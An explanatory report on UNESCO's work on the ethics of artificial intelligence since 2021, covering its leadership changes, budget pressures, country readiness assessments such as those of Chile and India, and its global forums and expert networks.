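# UNESCO's AI ethics work since 2021: Gabriela Ramos, her successors and the programmes they run

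## Who has led the work since 2021

On 23 November 2021 the member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), 193 of them at the time, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a global but not legally binding standard for how governments should handle AI. UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector became responsible for putting it into practice. Gabriela Ramos, a Mexican economist and diplomat, had headed the sector since 2020 as Assistant Director-General (ADG). Ramos and the Director-General who appointed her have since left. In May 2026 UNESCO advertised for one person to run both this sector and the natural sciences.

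### What the states agreed to

A UNESCO convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation needs no ratification and creates no such obligation. Under UNESCO's constitution, every government must still submit an adopted recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year and report periodically to UNESCO on what it has done, but a government that does neither faces no sanction.

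The opening resolution of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures fit their own constitutions. The *Recommendation* covers only ethical issues within UNESCO's mandate, mainly education, science, culture, and communication and information. It gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology.

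UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has 141 numbered paragraphs. It first sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful and just societies. Ten principles follow, including proportionality, safety, privacy, human oversight and transparency. Most of the remaining text covers eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being.

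Some of the policy provisions are quite specific. Humans should always take the final decision on a diagnosis or treatment. People should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, and to refuse the machine and ask for a human. A company from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when it exports to a country without any. But nearly all the provisions are worded with "should", and each government decides for itself how to act on them.

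Under the chapter on monitoring, states should likewise evaluate their own policies "credibly and transparently", according to their own conditions, and UNESCO can help them. Two of the kinds of help listed there became the main tools in the following years: the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), used to assess a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), used to assess a single AI system. UNESCO can't compel governments to use these tools and depends on its staff to persuade them, so it matters a good deal who leads the staff.

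### Who answers to whom

The Joint Inspection Unit, a small body of inspectors who examine agencies across the UN system, reviewed UNESCO's management in 2025. Its report, *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), gives the fullest recent description of the organisation and sets out its layers.

UNESCO's highest body is the General Conference of its member states, which have numbered 194 since the United States rejoined in July 2023. It sets the direction, approves the budget and adopts instruments such as the Recommendation. An Executive Board of 58 elected states meets twice a year to oversee the work between conferences. The Director-General runs the secretariat, with a deputy who coordinates across it. An ADG leads each of the five programme sectors: Education, Natural Sciences, Culture, Social and Human Sciences, and Communication and Information. Two more ADGs run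 administration and external relations. UNESCO also has 54 field offices, and every member state has a national commission that links its government and institutions to the Paris headquarters.

The specialists who work on AI ethics are a level or two below the Assistant Director-General (ADG). Dafna Feinholz, the longtime chief of UNESCO's section for bioethics and the ethics of science, led the staff who supported the drafting of the Recommendation and then worked on its application. An ADG is partly a manager and partly an envoy with access to ministers, while the specialists write the questionnaires and run the consultations.

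The design is weak because AI does not fit in one sector. Of the eleven policy areas, education and research, culture, and communication and information each match the remit of a different ADG, and the head of Social and Human Sciences has no authority over them. Goitsemang found that "siloed operations" limited work across sectors and that coordination between headquarters, field offices and institutes was uneven. Follow-up of the governing bodies' decisions was also split among the five sectors, with no common system for tracking it. These findings concern UNESCO as a whole, and the inspector did not test whether they held for AI ethics, but the same problems probably affect a programme that depends on so many sectors.

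### What Ramos led, and what others did

Ramos came to UNESCO from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that works on economic policy for a group of mostly rich countries. After posts in the Mexican foreign service, she directed the OECD's Mexico Centre from 2000 to 2006 and later became chief of staff to the OECD's Secretary-General, José Ángel Gurría. She was also the OECD's sherpa to the G20 and the G7, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit. While she was there, the OECD adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019, and the G20 took up a version of them soon afterwards. By the time Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, made her Assistant Director-General in 2020, Ramos had long experience of getting governments to agree on non-binding texts.

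Ramos is now a research affiliate at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. Its profile of her, *Gabriela Ramos*, credits her with having "spearheaded the adoption by 194 nations" of the Recommendation. UNESCO had only 193 members when they adopted the text in November 2021. The United States, the 194th, was outside the organisation at the time and rejoined twenty months later.

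"Spearheaded" is fair if it means that Ramos steered the text through its last and most political stage, but she did not begin the project or write the document. UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, known as COMEST, published a preliminary study in 2019. That November, before Ramos arrived, the General Conference instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on AI. Azoulay then named 24 outside specialists to an Ad Hoc Expert Group. The group, chaired by Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, wrote the first draft in 2020. Government experts negotiated the wording in the spring and summer of 2021, and the General Conference adopted the result that November.

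Ramos's sector organised and supported that process, but its larger role came afterwards, in putting the text into practice. Here too the states had set the programme in advance, since the document they adopted includes both the RAM and the EIA. UNESCO convened a second body, the High-Level Expert Group on implementation, to advise on turning the two paragraphs about them into working methods. Ramos's main personal contribution seems to have been the scale of the effort, both in the number of governments that agreed to an assessment and in the standing UNESCO gained as a place where ministers discuss AI.

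### The contest for Director-General

In March 2025 the Mexican government nominated Ramos to succeed Azoulay, whose second four-year term was ending. The candidacy was withdrawn in August 2025, before the Executive Board had voted.

UNESCO's Board nominates one candidate for Director-General, and the General Conference then approves or rejects the nomination (French Foreign Ministry, *Khaled El-Enany nominated for Director-General of UNESCO*, 2025). The Board nominated Khaled El-Enany on 6 October 2025. Massoud (2025), in *Unesco selects Egypt's Khaled El Enany as its new chief*, reported that El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister of antiquities and tourism, had campaigned on listening and visited 65 countries. The General Conference confirmed him in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, with 172 of 174 votes, according to Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's British national commission. El-Enany is an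 Egyptologist by training and the first Arab to hold the post.

Ramos and Firmin Edouard Matoko of the Republic of the Congo were both internal candidates. Matoko, whom El-Enany beat in the Board's vote, had been the ADG responsible for Africa and external relations. The Joint Inspection Unit gathered its evidence between April and August 2025, during the campaign, and one of Goitsemang's formal recommendations concerns internal candidacies.

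The finding is that UNESCO has a procedure for nominating candidates but no rules for candidates who already work there. Internal candidates have no guarantee of confidentiality or protection from retaliation, which may put good people off applying. They also don't have to take leave, declare interests or refrain from lobbying, so they can keep running part of the organisation while campaigning to lead it. Goitsemang asked the Executive Board to consider a framework with mandatory leave, ethical guidelines or disclosure rules, under independent supervision.

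Much of the review rests on interviews and staff surveys, which Goitsemang treats as evidence of perceptions. This finding is firmer, because anyone can check whether a rule exists. It concerns the rules, and the recommendation names no candidate and contains no judgement of how Ramos or Matoko behaved.

The exact date Ramos left UNESCO is not established. The Oxford profile describes the UNESCO post in the past tense but gives no departure date. Ramos had left by April 2026, when an official chart of the secretariat showed the post as vacant.

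### A new team, and one post for two sectors

El-Enany took office on 15 November 2025, according to *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany*, a biographical page from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. In April 2026 he had two deputies, according to *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* ("Organisation of the UNESCO Secretariat (Headquarters)", 2026), a chart from Japan's education ministry, MEXT. They were Qu Xing of China, who had served under Azoulay, and Åsa Regnér, a former Swedish government minister who had also been a deputy head of UN Women.

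Below them, the boxes for Natural Sciences and for Social and Human Sciences were both marked "vacant", with the name of Lidia Brito, a former science minister of Mozambique, in brackets beside each. Brito was already the ADG for Africa and external relations, so she was looking after three of UNESCO's seven sectors, and AI ethics was a fraction of one of them. The specialist staff could presumably carry on with assessments already under way, but she cannot have had much time for the envoy's side of the job.

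The vacancies preceded a merger. In May 2026 UNESCO advertised a single position. The notice, UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Sciences* (2026), described a "Sciences Sector" whose head would oversee both the natural sciences programme and the social and human sciences programme. The two programmes keep their separate numbers in the budget, so for now they mainly share a head. Applications closed on 12 May. The contract is for two years, renewable, at a starting salary of about $249,000.

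The idea of merging the two sectors was not new. Goitsemang describes it as a prominent proposal that was "gaining traction". The argument was that the sectors' mandates were converging and that the problems called for several disciplines at once. In a survey for the review, nearly 90 percent of respondents preferred comprehensive structural reform to gradual adjustment, though they were not endorsing this merger in particular. Goitsemang also wanted an independent task force, set up by the end of 2026, to examine the whole structure first. UNESCO advertised the merged post well before that deadline, and it is unclear whether the review influenced the decision.

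There is a reasonable case that the merger would help UNESCO's work on AI ethics. Questions about AI are technical as well as moral, and an ADG with both kinds of expertise to draw on could bring scientists into work that ethicists and lawyers have dominated. The merger would also remove one of the internal barriers criticised in the review.

The breadth of the advertised job could dilute its focus on AI. The duties include international scientific cooperation, youth policy, intercultural dialogue, philosophy, and sport and anti-doping, but do not mention AI by name. The closest is helping member states manage the "ethical, legal, environmental and societal implications" of science and technology in general. Candidates needed an advanced degree in a field related to the sciences, extensive experience of scientific research and cooperation, and a record of difficult international negotiation.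 A social scientist might qualify, but the description seems aimed at a research administrator. Ramos, whose career was in economic diplomacy, would not have been an obvious match.

The new ADG takes on both AI ethics, one of UNESCO's better-regarded programmes, and the natural sciences, one of its most troubled portfolios. The natural sciences may well take up more of the ADG's time. Goitsemang names the ethics of AI, along with world heritage and the protection of journalists, as an area where UNESCO has real authority and a distinctive role, though the inspector asserts this without measuring it. The natural sciences receive some of the review's sharpest criticism, for old activities that have struggled to show their relevance and for overlap with other UN agencies.

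El-Enany filled comparable posts that spring. Chen Qun, a Chinese physicist and education specialist, became ADG for education in April, according to ICCSD's *UNESCO Appoints Chinese Professor Chen Qun as Assistant Director-general for Education* (2026). Nayef Al-Fayez of Jordan became ADG for culture in June, according to IFACCA's *Nayef H. Al-Fayez appointed as UNESCO Assistant Director-General for Culture* (2026). It is unclear whether El-Enany has appointed anyone to the sciences post.

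In public, at least, someone more senior has spoken about AI ethics. Regnér spoke for UNESCO when it and Saudi Arabia opened the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh in September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). The new leadership may have sent a deputy head because it takes AI seriously, or because that is ordinary protocol for an event with a host government. One speech is not enough to tell which.

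### The American withdrawal

Whoever runs the merged sector will have less money to count on, because the United States is due to leave UNESCO for the third time at the end of December 2026.

Goitsemang puts the lost American share at 22 percent of member states' compulsory dues, which make up UNESCO's regular budget. The dues came to about $685 million for 2024 and 2025 together, so the American share was roughly $150 million, or $75 million a year. The $150 million was only 8 percent of UNESCO's total income for the two years, which was about $1.9 billion and included voluntary contributions from governments and other donors.

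The smaller figure is a somewhat misleading guide to the damage. Donors tightly earmark about 85 percent of the voluntary money, so UNESCO cannot simply move a grant for schools in one country to the salaries of an ethics team in Paris. Dues are the flexible part of the budget, and in real terms they have not grown for more than a decade. According to the review, earmarked funds already cover some staff and statutory costs that the dues were meant to pay for, so UNESCO has little room in its budget to absorb a cut.

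UNESCO faced a similar loss in 2011, when the United States and Israel stopped paying after it admitted Palestine as a member. It had to cut about $188 million, or 29 percent, from its plans for 2012 and 2013. It froze or cancelled activities, cut staff and sought voluntary contributions, which is how it came to depend on earmarked grants. UNESCO is in some ways better placed this time. Voluntary contributions have more than doubled, from $463 million in 2010–2011 to about $1.09 billion in 2024–2025, and the withdrawal has come with more than a year's notice. But managers told the inspector that voluntary contributions might shrink in 2025 after a record year. Goitsemang also criticised UNESCO for presenting budgets to the Executive Board without alternative scenarios in case the income did not arrive.

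The review lists education, heritage protection and freedom of expression, where American support had been especially important, as the areas expected to suffer most directly. AI ethics is not among them. The AI ethics programme has a clear purpose and a good reputation, so it should also attract donors more easily than most, but it would then depend on them more. If grants pay for a growing share of the country assessments, donors will have more say over which countries get one, and a government that no donor is interested in may wait a long time.

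## How the country readiness assessments work

Paragraph 49 of the Recommendation notes that countries will be at "different stages of readiness" to carry it out, because their laws, schools, economies and infrastructure differ. UNESCO therefore undertook to develop a method to help "interested Member States" assess how ready they are. It launched this method, the RAM, in Prague on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum, and published the questionnaire in 2023. UNESCO's staff wrote the first draft, and the more than 20 members of the High-Level Expert Group reviewed it in five subgroups.

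### From request to report

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) outlines a process that field offices can adapt to each country. An assessment begins when a government asks for one, or when UNESCO's field offices and headquarters choose a country. UNESCO then looks for high-level political support, because without it the ministries may not cooperate with the people doing the assessment. At the same time, it sets up a national team, which ideally includes the ministry in charge of digital policy, other ministries, UNESCO's national commission, academics, civil society and business.

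A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles its answers. UNESCO staff in Paris help, and an outside specialist may too, sometimes from the AI Ethics Experts Without Borders roster. The government shows its support at a launch event, where UNESCO also trains the team and everyone agrees on a timetable.

The team then fills in the questionnaire. Many of the figures come from public datasets, so UNESCO can enter them in advance and let the country correct them. The team can skip questions as long as it covers every category. It may hold a workshop halfway through to deal with gaps, and may need to go back to its political backers for data that is hard to get. Near the end, it presents a draft to a wider group at a workshop to validate the findings. UNESCO publishes the final report on its online observatory, with a roadmap of reforms prepared in consultation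 with the government. A country can ask for a new assessment later to measure its progress.

Outside donors pay for much of this work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded the work in Chile and supported India's assessment. UNESCO says its project with the foundation also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. The European Union has paid for assessments elsewhere. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser acknowledged, when describing the plans there, that the budget affects how thorough an assessment can be. When money is short, one consultant may have to cover several countries.

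### What the questionnaire asks

The first few questions are general and cover which ministries are responsible for AI and the obstacles to regulating it. The rest are grouped under five dimensions. Some answers are numbers, and others are descriptions of a law or policy.

| Dimension | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether the national AI strategy has a budget; whether people can have their personal data deleted; whether government needs special approval before buying an AI system |
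| Social and cultural | The gap between men and women in internet use; whether there is online data for training AI in indigenous languages; whether any policy considers AI's use of land and water |
| Scientific and educational | AI publications per capita; AI patents per capita; whether the public can take courses on AI ethics |
| Economic | The share of job vacancies that require AI skills; how much companies spend on AI services; whether there is a strategy for AI's effects on jobs |
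| Technological and infrastructural | The share of people with electricity; the distance to the nearest data centre; whether the country takes part in setting international AI standards |

Most of the questions about laws and policies have a follow-up question about whether anyone has assessed how well the measure works. This is the best feature of the design, because it is much easier for a government to list its strategies than to show that they have achieved anything.

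Some of the numerical indicators are poor. One is the number of "grandmasters" per capita on Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions. Chile had one grandmaster, which its report converted to 0.00000005 per capita. The number of AI publications is a more sensible indicator, but it varies greatly depending on who counts them. For 2012 to 2023, Chile's national AI centre found 4,103 and the OECD found 13,627, although both drew on the same database.

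The RAM produces no overall score or ranking. UNESCO wants countries to exchange experience instead of competing, though it leaves room for comparisons on particular topics. The reports do quote other organisations' rankings, such as Chile's 74th place in a global cybersecurity index. Leaving out an overall score seems right, because existing rankings of AI readiness often disagree and a government can easily spend money on whatever an index happens to measure. But a second assessment of the same country will have no simple baseline, so someone will have to compare two long reports line by line.

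No indicator addresses frontier AI. UNESCO launched the RAM two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the questionnaire does not mention large language models. Its most relevant questions are whether regulators or courts can demand information about how an AI system works, and whether the national strategy requires impact assessments before AI is used in certain fields. No question covers whether anyone in government can test a powerful model, or whether there is a plan for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The questionnaire counts data centres but not the specialised chips inside them. These omissions were understandable in 2022, but by 2026 they are a serious gap, even for the many countries that will never have a frontier developer, because their hospitals, banks and ministries are exposed to these models anyway.

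### How the Ethical Impact Assessment differs

An EIA would typically examine a system that a ministry wants to buy to help decide who receives a benefit. UNESCO designed the EIA to assess whether there are enough procedural safeguards to make the system comply with the Recommendation, and what good or harm might come from buying it and using it in that setting.

A good RAM report does not replace an EIA, because a government with excellent laws can still buy a bad system. UNESCO presents the EIA at the RAM's concluding workshop, where the national team discusses whether to adopt it.

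### Chile, the first to finish

Chile already had a national AI policy, dating from 2021, when it began the RAM. The policy included 70 priority actions, 185 initiatives and a budget of about $32 million, and the government was revising it during the assessment. Foresight Consultancy collected the information and drafted UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023). The science ministry coordinated the work, and about ten other ministries and government offices supplied much of the information.

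In June and July 2023 the ministry and UNESCO held consultations on six subjects, including work, democracy, regulation and the environment. More than 200 people took part across six regions, and more than 100 joined online. They were optimistic that AI could improve productivity and public services, but worried about privacy, jobs, the energy that large models consume, and dependence on a few foreign companies whose systems might not suit Chile.

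The report's strongest criticisms were of Chile's laws. The data protection act dated from 1999, and only four of sixty proposed amendments had passed. The act's penalties were too weak, and no single authority enforced it. No law covered government purchases of AI, although the procurement agency had issued guidance in December 2022. Nobody had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and people harmed by one had no specific means of redress.

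Chile's results in other areas were mixed. It had fast broadband and electricity for everyone, but only 15 data centres, and it spent 0.34 percent of GDP on research and development, far below most OECD countries. Women used the internet as much as men, but attainment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics was about 7 percent for women and 39 percent for men, even though girls and boys did almost equally well in international science tests.

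The findings on whether policies work were discouraging. Many measures, including the plan to close the digital divide and the policy on gender equality in science, had not yet been evaluated. One of the exceptions was a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren, for which the budget office had found no evidence of better grades or attendance.

Twenty recommendations followed, ten of them marked as high priority. Each named the institutions responsible and a period for doing the work. The most urgent was to pass two bills already in Congress, one on data protection and one on cybersecurity. Others were to:

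- create a specialised body to monitor AI policy and the use of AI systems
- put ethical principles into the rules for government purchasing
- help municipalities write AI strategies of their own
- add AI and ethics to the school curriculum
- plan retraining for workers whose jobs AI affects
- rewrite the national AI policy to include the principles of the Recommendation

According to the report, Chile did not consider AI's use of land and water, but the report recommended simpler permits for data centres to attract investment. It also proposed a working group to study the environmental impact, though a cautious government might have wanted that study before simplifying the permits.

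On 2 May 2024 Chile launched its updated AI policy and action plan and introduced an AI bill, at an event that Azoulay attended. UNESCO (2024) presented the policy, plan and bill as following its recommendations. The data protection and cybersecurity bills became law in 2024.

That record looks good, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the RAM. Both urgent bills were in Congress before the report came out, and the data protection bill was close to passing. The policy was already under revision, and members of Congress had introduced their own AI bill in April 2023. UNESCO's clearest influence was probably on the ethics chapter of the new policy, and perhaps on the timing of the rest. A UNESCO report can help a minister who already wants the reform it recommends, but that is a smaller contribution than the press release implies.

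### India's report

UNESCO and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched the Indian report in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. According to UNESCO (2026), the work took about eighteen months, and more than 600 people from government, companies, universities and civil society contributed. That is about twice as many as in Chile, though India's population is some seventy times larger. The five regional consultations took place in four big cities, but the report also found that people in smaller cities knew less about AI and had less access to the government's computing schemes, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*.

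India is a much bigger force in AI than Chile. According to its report, it has 16 percent of the world's AI talent, with more than 86,000 AI patents filed since 2010. Chile's assessors listed the faults of a particular act, but India's were less specific about the law and recommended a comprehensive review to find the gaps. They also recommended better coordination between the central government and the states, and more planning for workers in the informal economy. Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform* (2026) describes the most concrete proposal, a national platform to track which jobs are at risk and direct workers towards training and new roles.

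S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the work would help inform India's AI policy, but it is too early to know whether it has.

### How many countries

UNESCO's country totals need careful reading. When it published the questionnaire in 2023, UNESCO promised to support more than 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. Around the start of 2024, just after Chile's report came out, it described "ongoing work with more than fifty countries". By 2026 the total had reached about 80.

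These figures count countries working with the method at any stage, so they give little indication of how many have finished. Kazakhstan launched its assessment only in May 2026, as AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported. Bangladesh, Bahrain, Cambodia, Chile and India have published reports. The number of published reports is therefore lower than 80, but the headline figure comes with no breakdown. UNESCO would benefit from reporting separately how many assessments have been started, completed and published.

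### Weak points in the method

Governments help to assess themselves by sitting on the national team, supplying much of the data and helping to shape the roadmap. In India, one of UNESCO's partners was the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that carries out much of the policy under review. In El Salvador, it was the national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. This involvement gives governments plenty of chances to soften findings they dislike before publication.

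UNESCO's safeguards are the independent consultant and the outsiders on the team. These help, but the consultant needs the ministries' cooperation, and UNESCO only suggests who should be on the team. The published reports do include criticism. Chile's bluntly criticises the data protection act, and the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that the country has no finalised AI strategy and that its institutions are fragmented. Many of the questions are about whether a law exists and what it covers, which anyone can check. The bigger risk is probably in more subjective judgements, such as how well a law works or whom a consultation reached.

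Overlap with other UN agencies is another problem. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has run its own Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessments since 2024, and ITU (2025) has published a separate readiness framework, so a small ministry could end up answering similar questions two or three times. The agencies have reduced some of this duplication. UNDP looks at government as both an enabler and a user of AI, and takes its ethical guidance from UNESCO's framework. The two also work together in some countries, and UNDP's website carries the Bangladesh RAM report. This still doesn't explain why governments need several assessments to choose from.

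UNDP has gone further than UNESCO in questioning the idea of readiness. Its paper *Reading AI Readiness Backwards*, published in July 2026, draws on 26 UNDP assessments, with 10 more in progress. Like the RAM, it doesn't rank countries. It argues that "readiness" suggests a country is preparing for something in the future, when AI is already arriving through procurement, vendors' platforms and infrastructure choices. The useful question is then where a government is becoming dependent and what it needs to stay in control.

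This criticism also applies to the RAM. UNESCO's questionnaire covers the rules for buying AI in some detail, but it has no indicator for which AI systems government agencies already use or how hard it would be to change supplier. UNDP's review is limited because its 26 countries are not a representative sample, as UNDP acknowledges, and because UNDP is drawing lessons from its own work. The review also looks for patterns in how countries adopt AI, not at whether an assessment improved any country's policy.

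The evidence on that point is thin for the RAM too. Follow-up is voluntary, and a government can accept a roadmap, hold a launch event and do nothing more. UNESCO responds that the process is a cycle in which countries can return for a new assessment and track their progress, but they have to ask for it. Some governments seem to take the results seriously. Laos announced that its national AI strategy would draw on its RAM findings, according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. That is a statement of intent, and most of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. For example, Foresight Consulting (2024) published seven lessons from an assessment it carried out itself.

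There seems to be no independent study of whether a RAM changes policy. The ideal study would compare countries that had an assessment with similar countries that did not. A simpler one would check what a single government did about each recommendation in its report. Chile is the obvious candidate, because the periods set for all twenty of its recommendations run out by the end of 2026.

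## What the forums and expert networks do

Country assessments are voluntary, and UNESCO does much of its work persuading governments to undertake them at the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. It has held the forum four times since 2022, bringing together ministers, officials, researchers and companies. Between forums, it relies on groups of outside specialists to advise governments and write studies. The forums have grown, but attendance is much easier to document than any change in what governments did afterwards.

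### Prague, December 2022

The Czech government hosted the first forum on 13 December 2022, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Inria Chile (2023), the Chilean branch of a French public institute for computing research, lists 13 governments among those that took part. Eight of the 13 were European and none was African. Ramos and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the two keynotes.

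The main business was to present the RAM and the EIA. The panel on the EIA included an official from the American standards agency, NIST, although the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. Nayat Sánchez-Pi, the head of Inria Chile, argued on the same panel that AI systems should be ethically evaluated throughout their development. Sánchez-Pi wanted checks built into popular open-source tools such as scikit-learn, a machine learning library, so that developers with little expertise would get them automatically. The EIA is instead a set of questions that officials and developers answer about a system. This is easier for a ministry to adopt, but it only works if someone chooses to use it.

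### Slovenia, February 2024

The second forum took place on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre, near Kranj. More than 600 people from nearly 70 countries attended, according to *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024), a report on the Slovenian government website GOV.SI.

Officials from 15 countries described their progress on AI policy. Jamaica had put three people under 30 on its working group, and Romania had an AI adviser in the prime minister's office whom companies could also consult. Another small government could copy either arrangement within weeks, and such exchanges are probably the most useful thing the forums offer.

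GOV.SI reported that about 50 countries were already using the RAM and that another 150 would soon join them. This was optimistic, since the total would exceed the number of UNESCO member states.

UNESCO also presented its Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a website it was setting up with ITU and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The observatory was to collect the country reports, examples of good practice and research on new technologies. It is one of the few forum launches that anyone can inspect.

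The best-known event in Slovenia was a signing ceremony. Eight organisations agreed to respect human rights when they design, develop, buy, sell or use AI, and to act on any harm it causes, as Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) reported. They were:

- GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators
- INNIT
- Lenovo Group
- LG AI Research
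- Mastercard
- Microsoft
- Salesforce
- Telefónica

Microsoft and Telefónica already chaired UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, a group of companies active in Latin America, which helps explain the mix of companies. Several of the eight companies buy or deploy AI more than they develop it, so the promise about purchasing may matter more than it first appears. For example, a bank card company that refused to buy a discriminatory fraud detector would protect many people.

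Microsoft was the only signatory close to the frontier of AI development. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign. The agreement is voluntary, UNESCO has no power to inspect the companies, and there seems to be no public account of what any of them changed because of it. Arab News wrongly described it as the first time businesses had engaged with the UN about AI. Companies had been attending ITU's AI for Good summits since 2017.

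### Bangkok, June 2025

Thailand co-hosted the third forum, the first in Asia, from 24 to 27 June 2025. It was the last forum before Ramos left UNESCO and took place during the campaign for Director-General.

The attendance figures conflict. In *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*, Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, reports more than 1,200 participants from 88 countries. In *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026), IRCAI reports more than 2,700 from 90 countries. IRCAI is a research centre in Ljubljana that works under UNESCO's auspices and helped run part of the forum. The higher figure may include people who followed online, but neither organisation explains how it counted. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is still twice the attendance at the forum in Slovenia.

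The programme had 22 thematic sessions and 11 side events, and covered quantum computing and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) as well as AI. Participants also produced an outcome statement, drafted by a working group that included Fadi Daou, the head of the Geneva-based ethics foundation Globethics. The main launches were two networks, one for AI regulators and one for civil society and universities.

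### Riyadh, September 2026

Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth forum, the first in an Arab country, from 14 to 17 September 2026, with the official opening on the 15th. The organisers were the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), UNESCO, and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Riyadh centre affiliated with UNESCO. Xinhua's Arabic service reported 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers in over 30 sessions and workshops. Before the forum, the organisers expected 95 countries to take part, according to *UNESCO highlights innovation topics* (2026) by UNA, the news agency union of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

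A forum gives its host an audience for its own policies. In the opening speech, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, listed the data protection law of 2021, ethics principles issued in 2022, and a national framework for managing AI risk launched in 2026. Alghamdi also said that a national scheme had taught the basics of AI to more than a million people. These are the host's own figures, which nobody checks at an opening ceremony.

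On the first full day, ministers met behind closed doors and a joint declaration followed. allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), which carries a Senegalese agency report, gives the fullest account of the text. The declaration calls on governments and others to:

- keep using the 2021 Recommendation as their common framework
- cooperate across borders, and with companies, universities and civil society
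- pay particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa
- narrow the gaps in access to AI skills and infrastructure

It also calls for more help from UNESCO for countries writing national AI strategies, with allowance for their different languages, cultures and capacities.

It is less clear who adopted the statement. According to the Senegalese report, about 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum, and a document was adopted at the end of the ministerial session. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) describes a joint statement that the three organisations in its title issued after that session. The second account is more cautious and probably more accurate, because those who attended did not necessarily sign the statement. The three issuers were also closely connected, as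 Alghamdi runs SDAIA, chairs ICAIRE's board and co-chaired the session with Regnér.

The declaration does not appear to be binding. It is not a treaty, and the reports of it mention no deadline, money or duty to report back. It is weaker than the Recommendation, which at least obliges governments to report periodically to UNESCO. Its value is mostly political, because a minister who wants to start a RAM or ask a donor for computing equipment can now cite a recent text. Much of the coverage traces back to the Saudi state news agency, so the host shaped the public account of what the ministers agreed.

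### AI Ethics Experts Without Borders

Forums last only a few days, so UNESCO set up AI Ethics Experts Without Borders (AIEB) to give ministries that want to write an AI law experts to consult in the months afterwards. Media India Group's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy* dates the launch to June 2023.

The European Commission provided the initial funding through an agreement with UNESCO worth about €4 million. The money paid for the experts and for training officials, with an emphasis on low-income countries. Announcing the agreement, Azoulay said UNESCO needed "to move faster", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence*. It is less clear who pays when a middle-income government asks for help.

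Governments can ask for advice on a particular policy or for longer support. According to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), the experts mostly work with the RAM and the EIA, and also contribute to UNESCO's publications. They complement the national consultants whom UNESCO hires to carry out a RAM. For example, an AIEB member can explain how other countries worded a similar law to a consultant who knows which ministry can block the reform.

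It is not clear how UNESCO chooses the experts. One member, Caitlin Corrigan, is the executive director of the Institute for Ethics in AI (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich. She also belongs to Women4Ethical AI and helped present its main study. Using the same people in several groups saves time because they already know UNESCO's methods, but a government asking for a second opinion may get it from the same few people.

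There seems to be no public case that names the government, the request, the expert who answered it and the result. Discretion may be part of the reason, since ministries don't always want to publicise that they needed help. But AIEB has existed for more than three years with public funding, and without even a few such cases, outsiders can't tell whether its advice is good or how often governments ask for it.

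### Women4Ethical AI

Under the Recommendation's chapter on gender, governments should set aside public money for gender equality, include women in their digital plans and keep stereotypes out of AI systems. UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI in April 2023 to promote these provisions, with 17 women from universities, companies, civil society and regulators. Ramos co-chaired it with Alessandra Sala, who led AI work at the image company Shutterstock. The platform aims to get more women into the design and governance of AI, and to reduce the harm AI does to women outside the field.

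Its early publicity used some weak numbers. UNESCO said women made up only 12 percent of AI researchers, a figure from a 2018 count of authors at three leading machine learning conferences. Those authors are a small and elite part of the field, and the count was already five years old when UNESCO used it.

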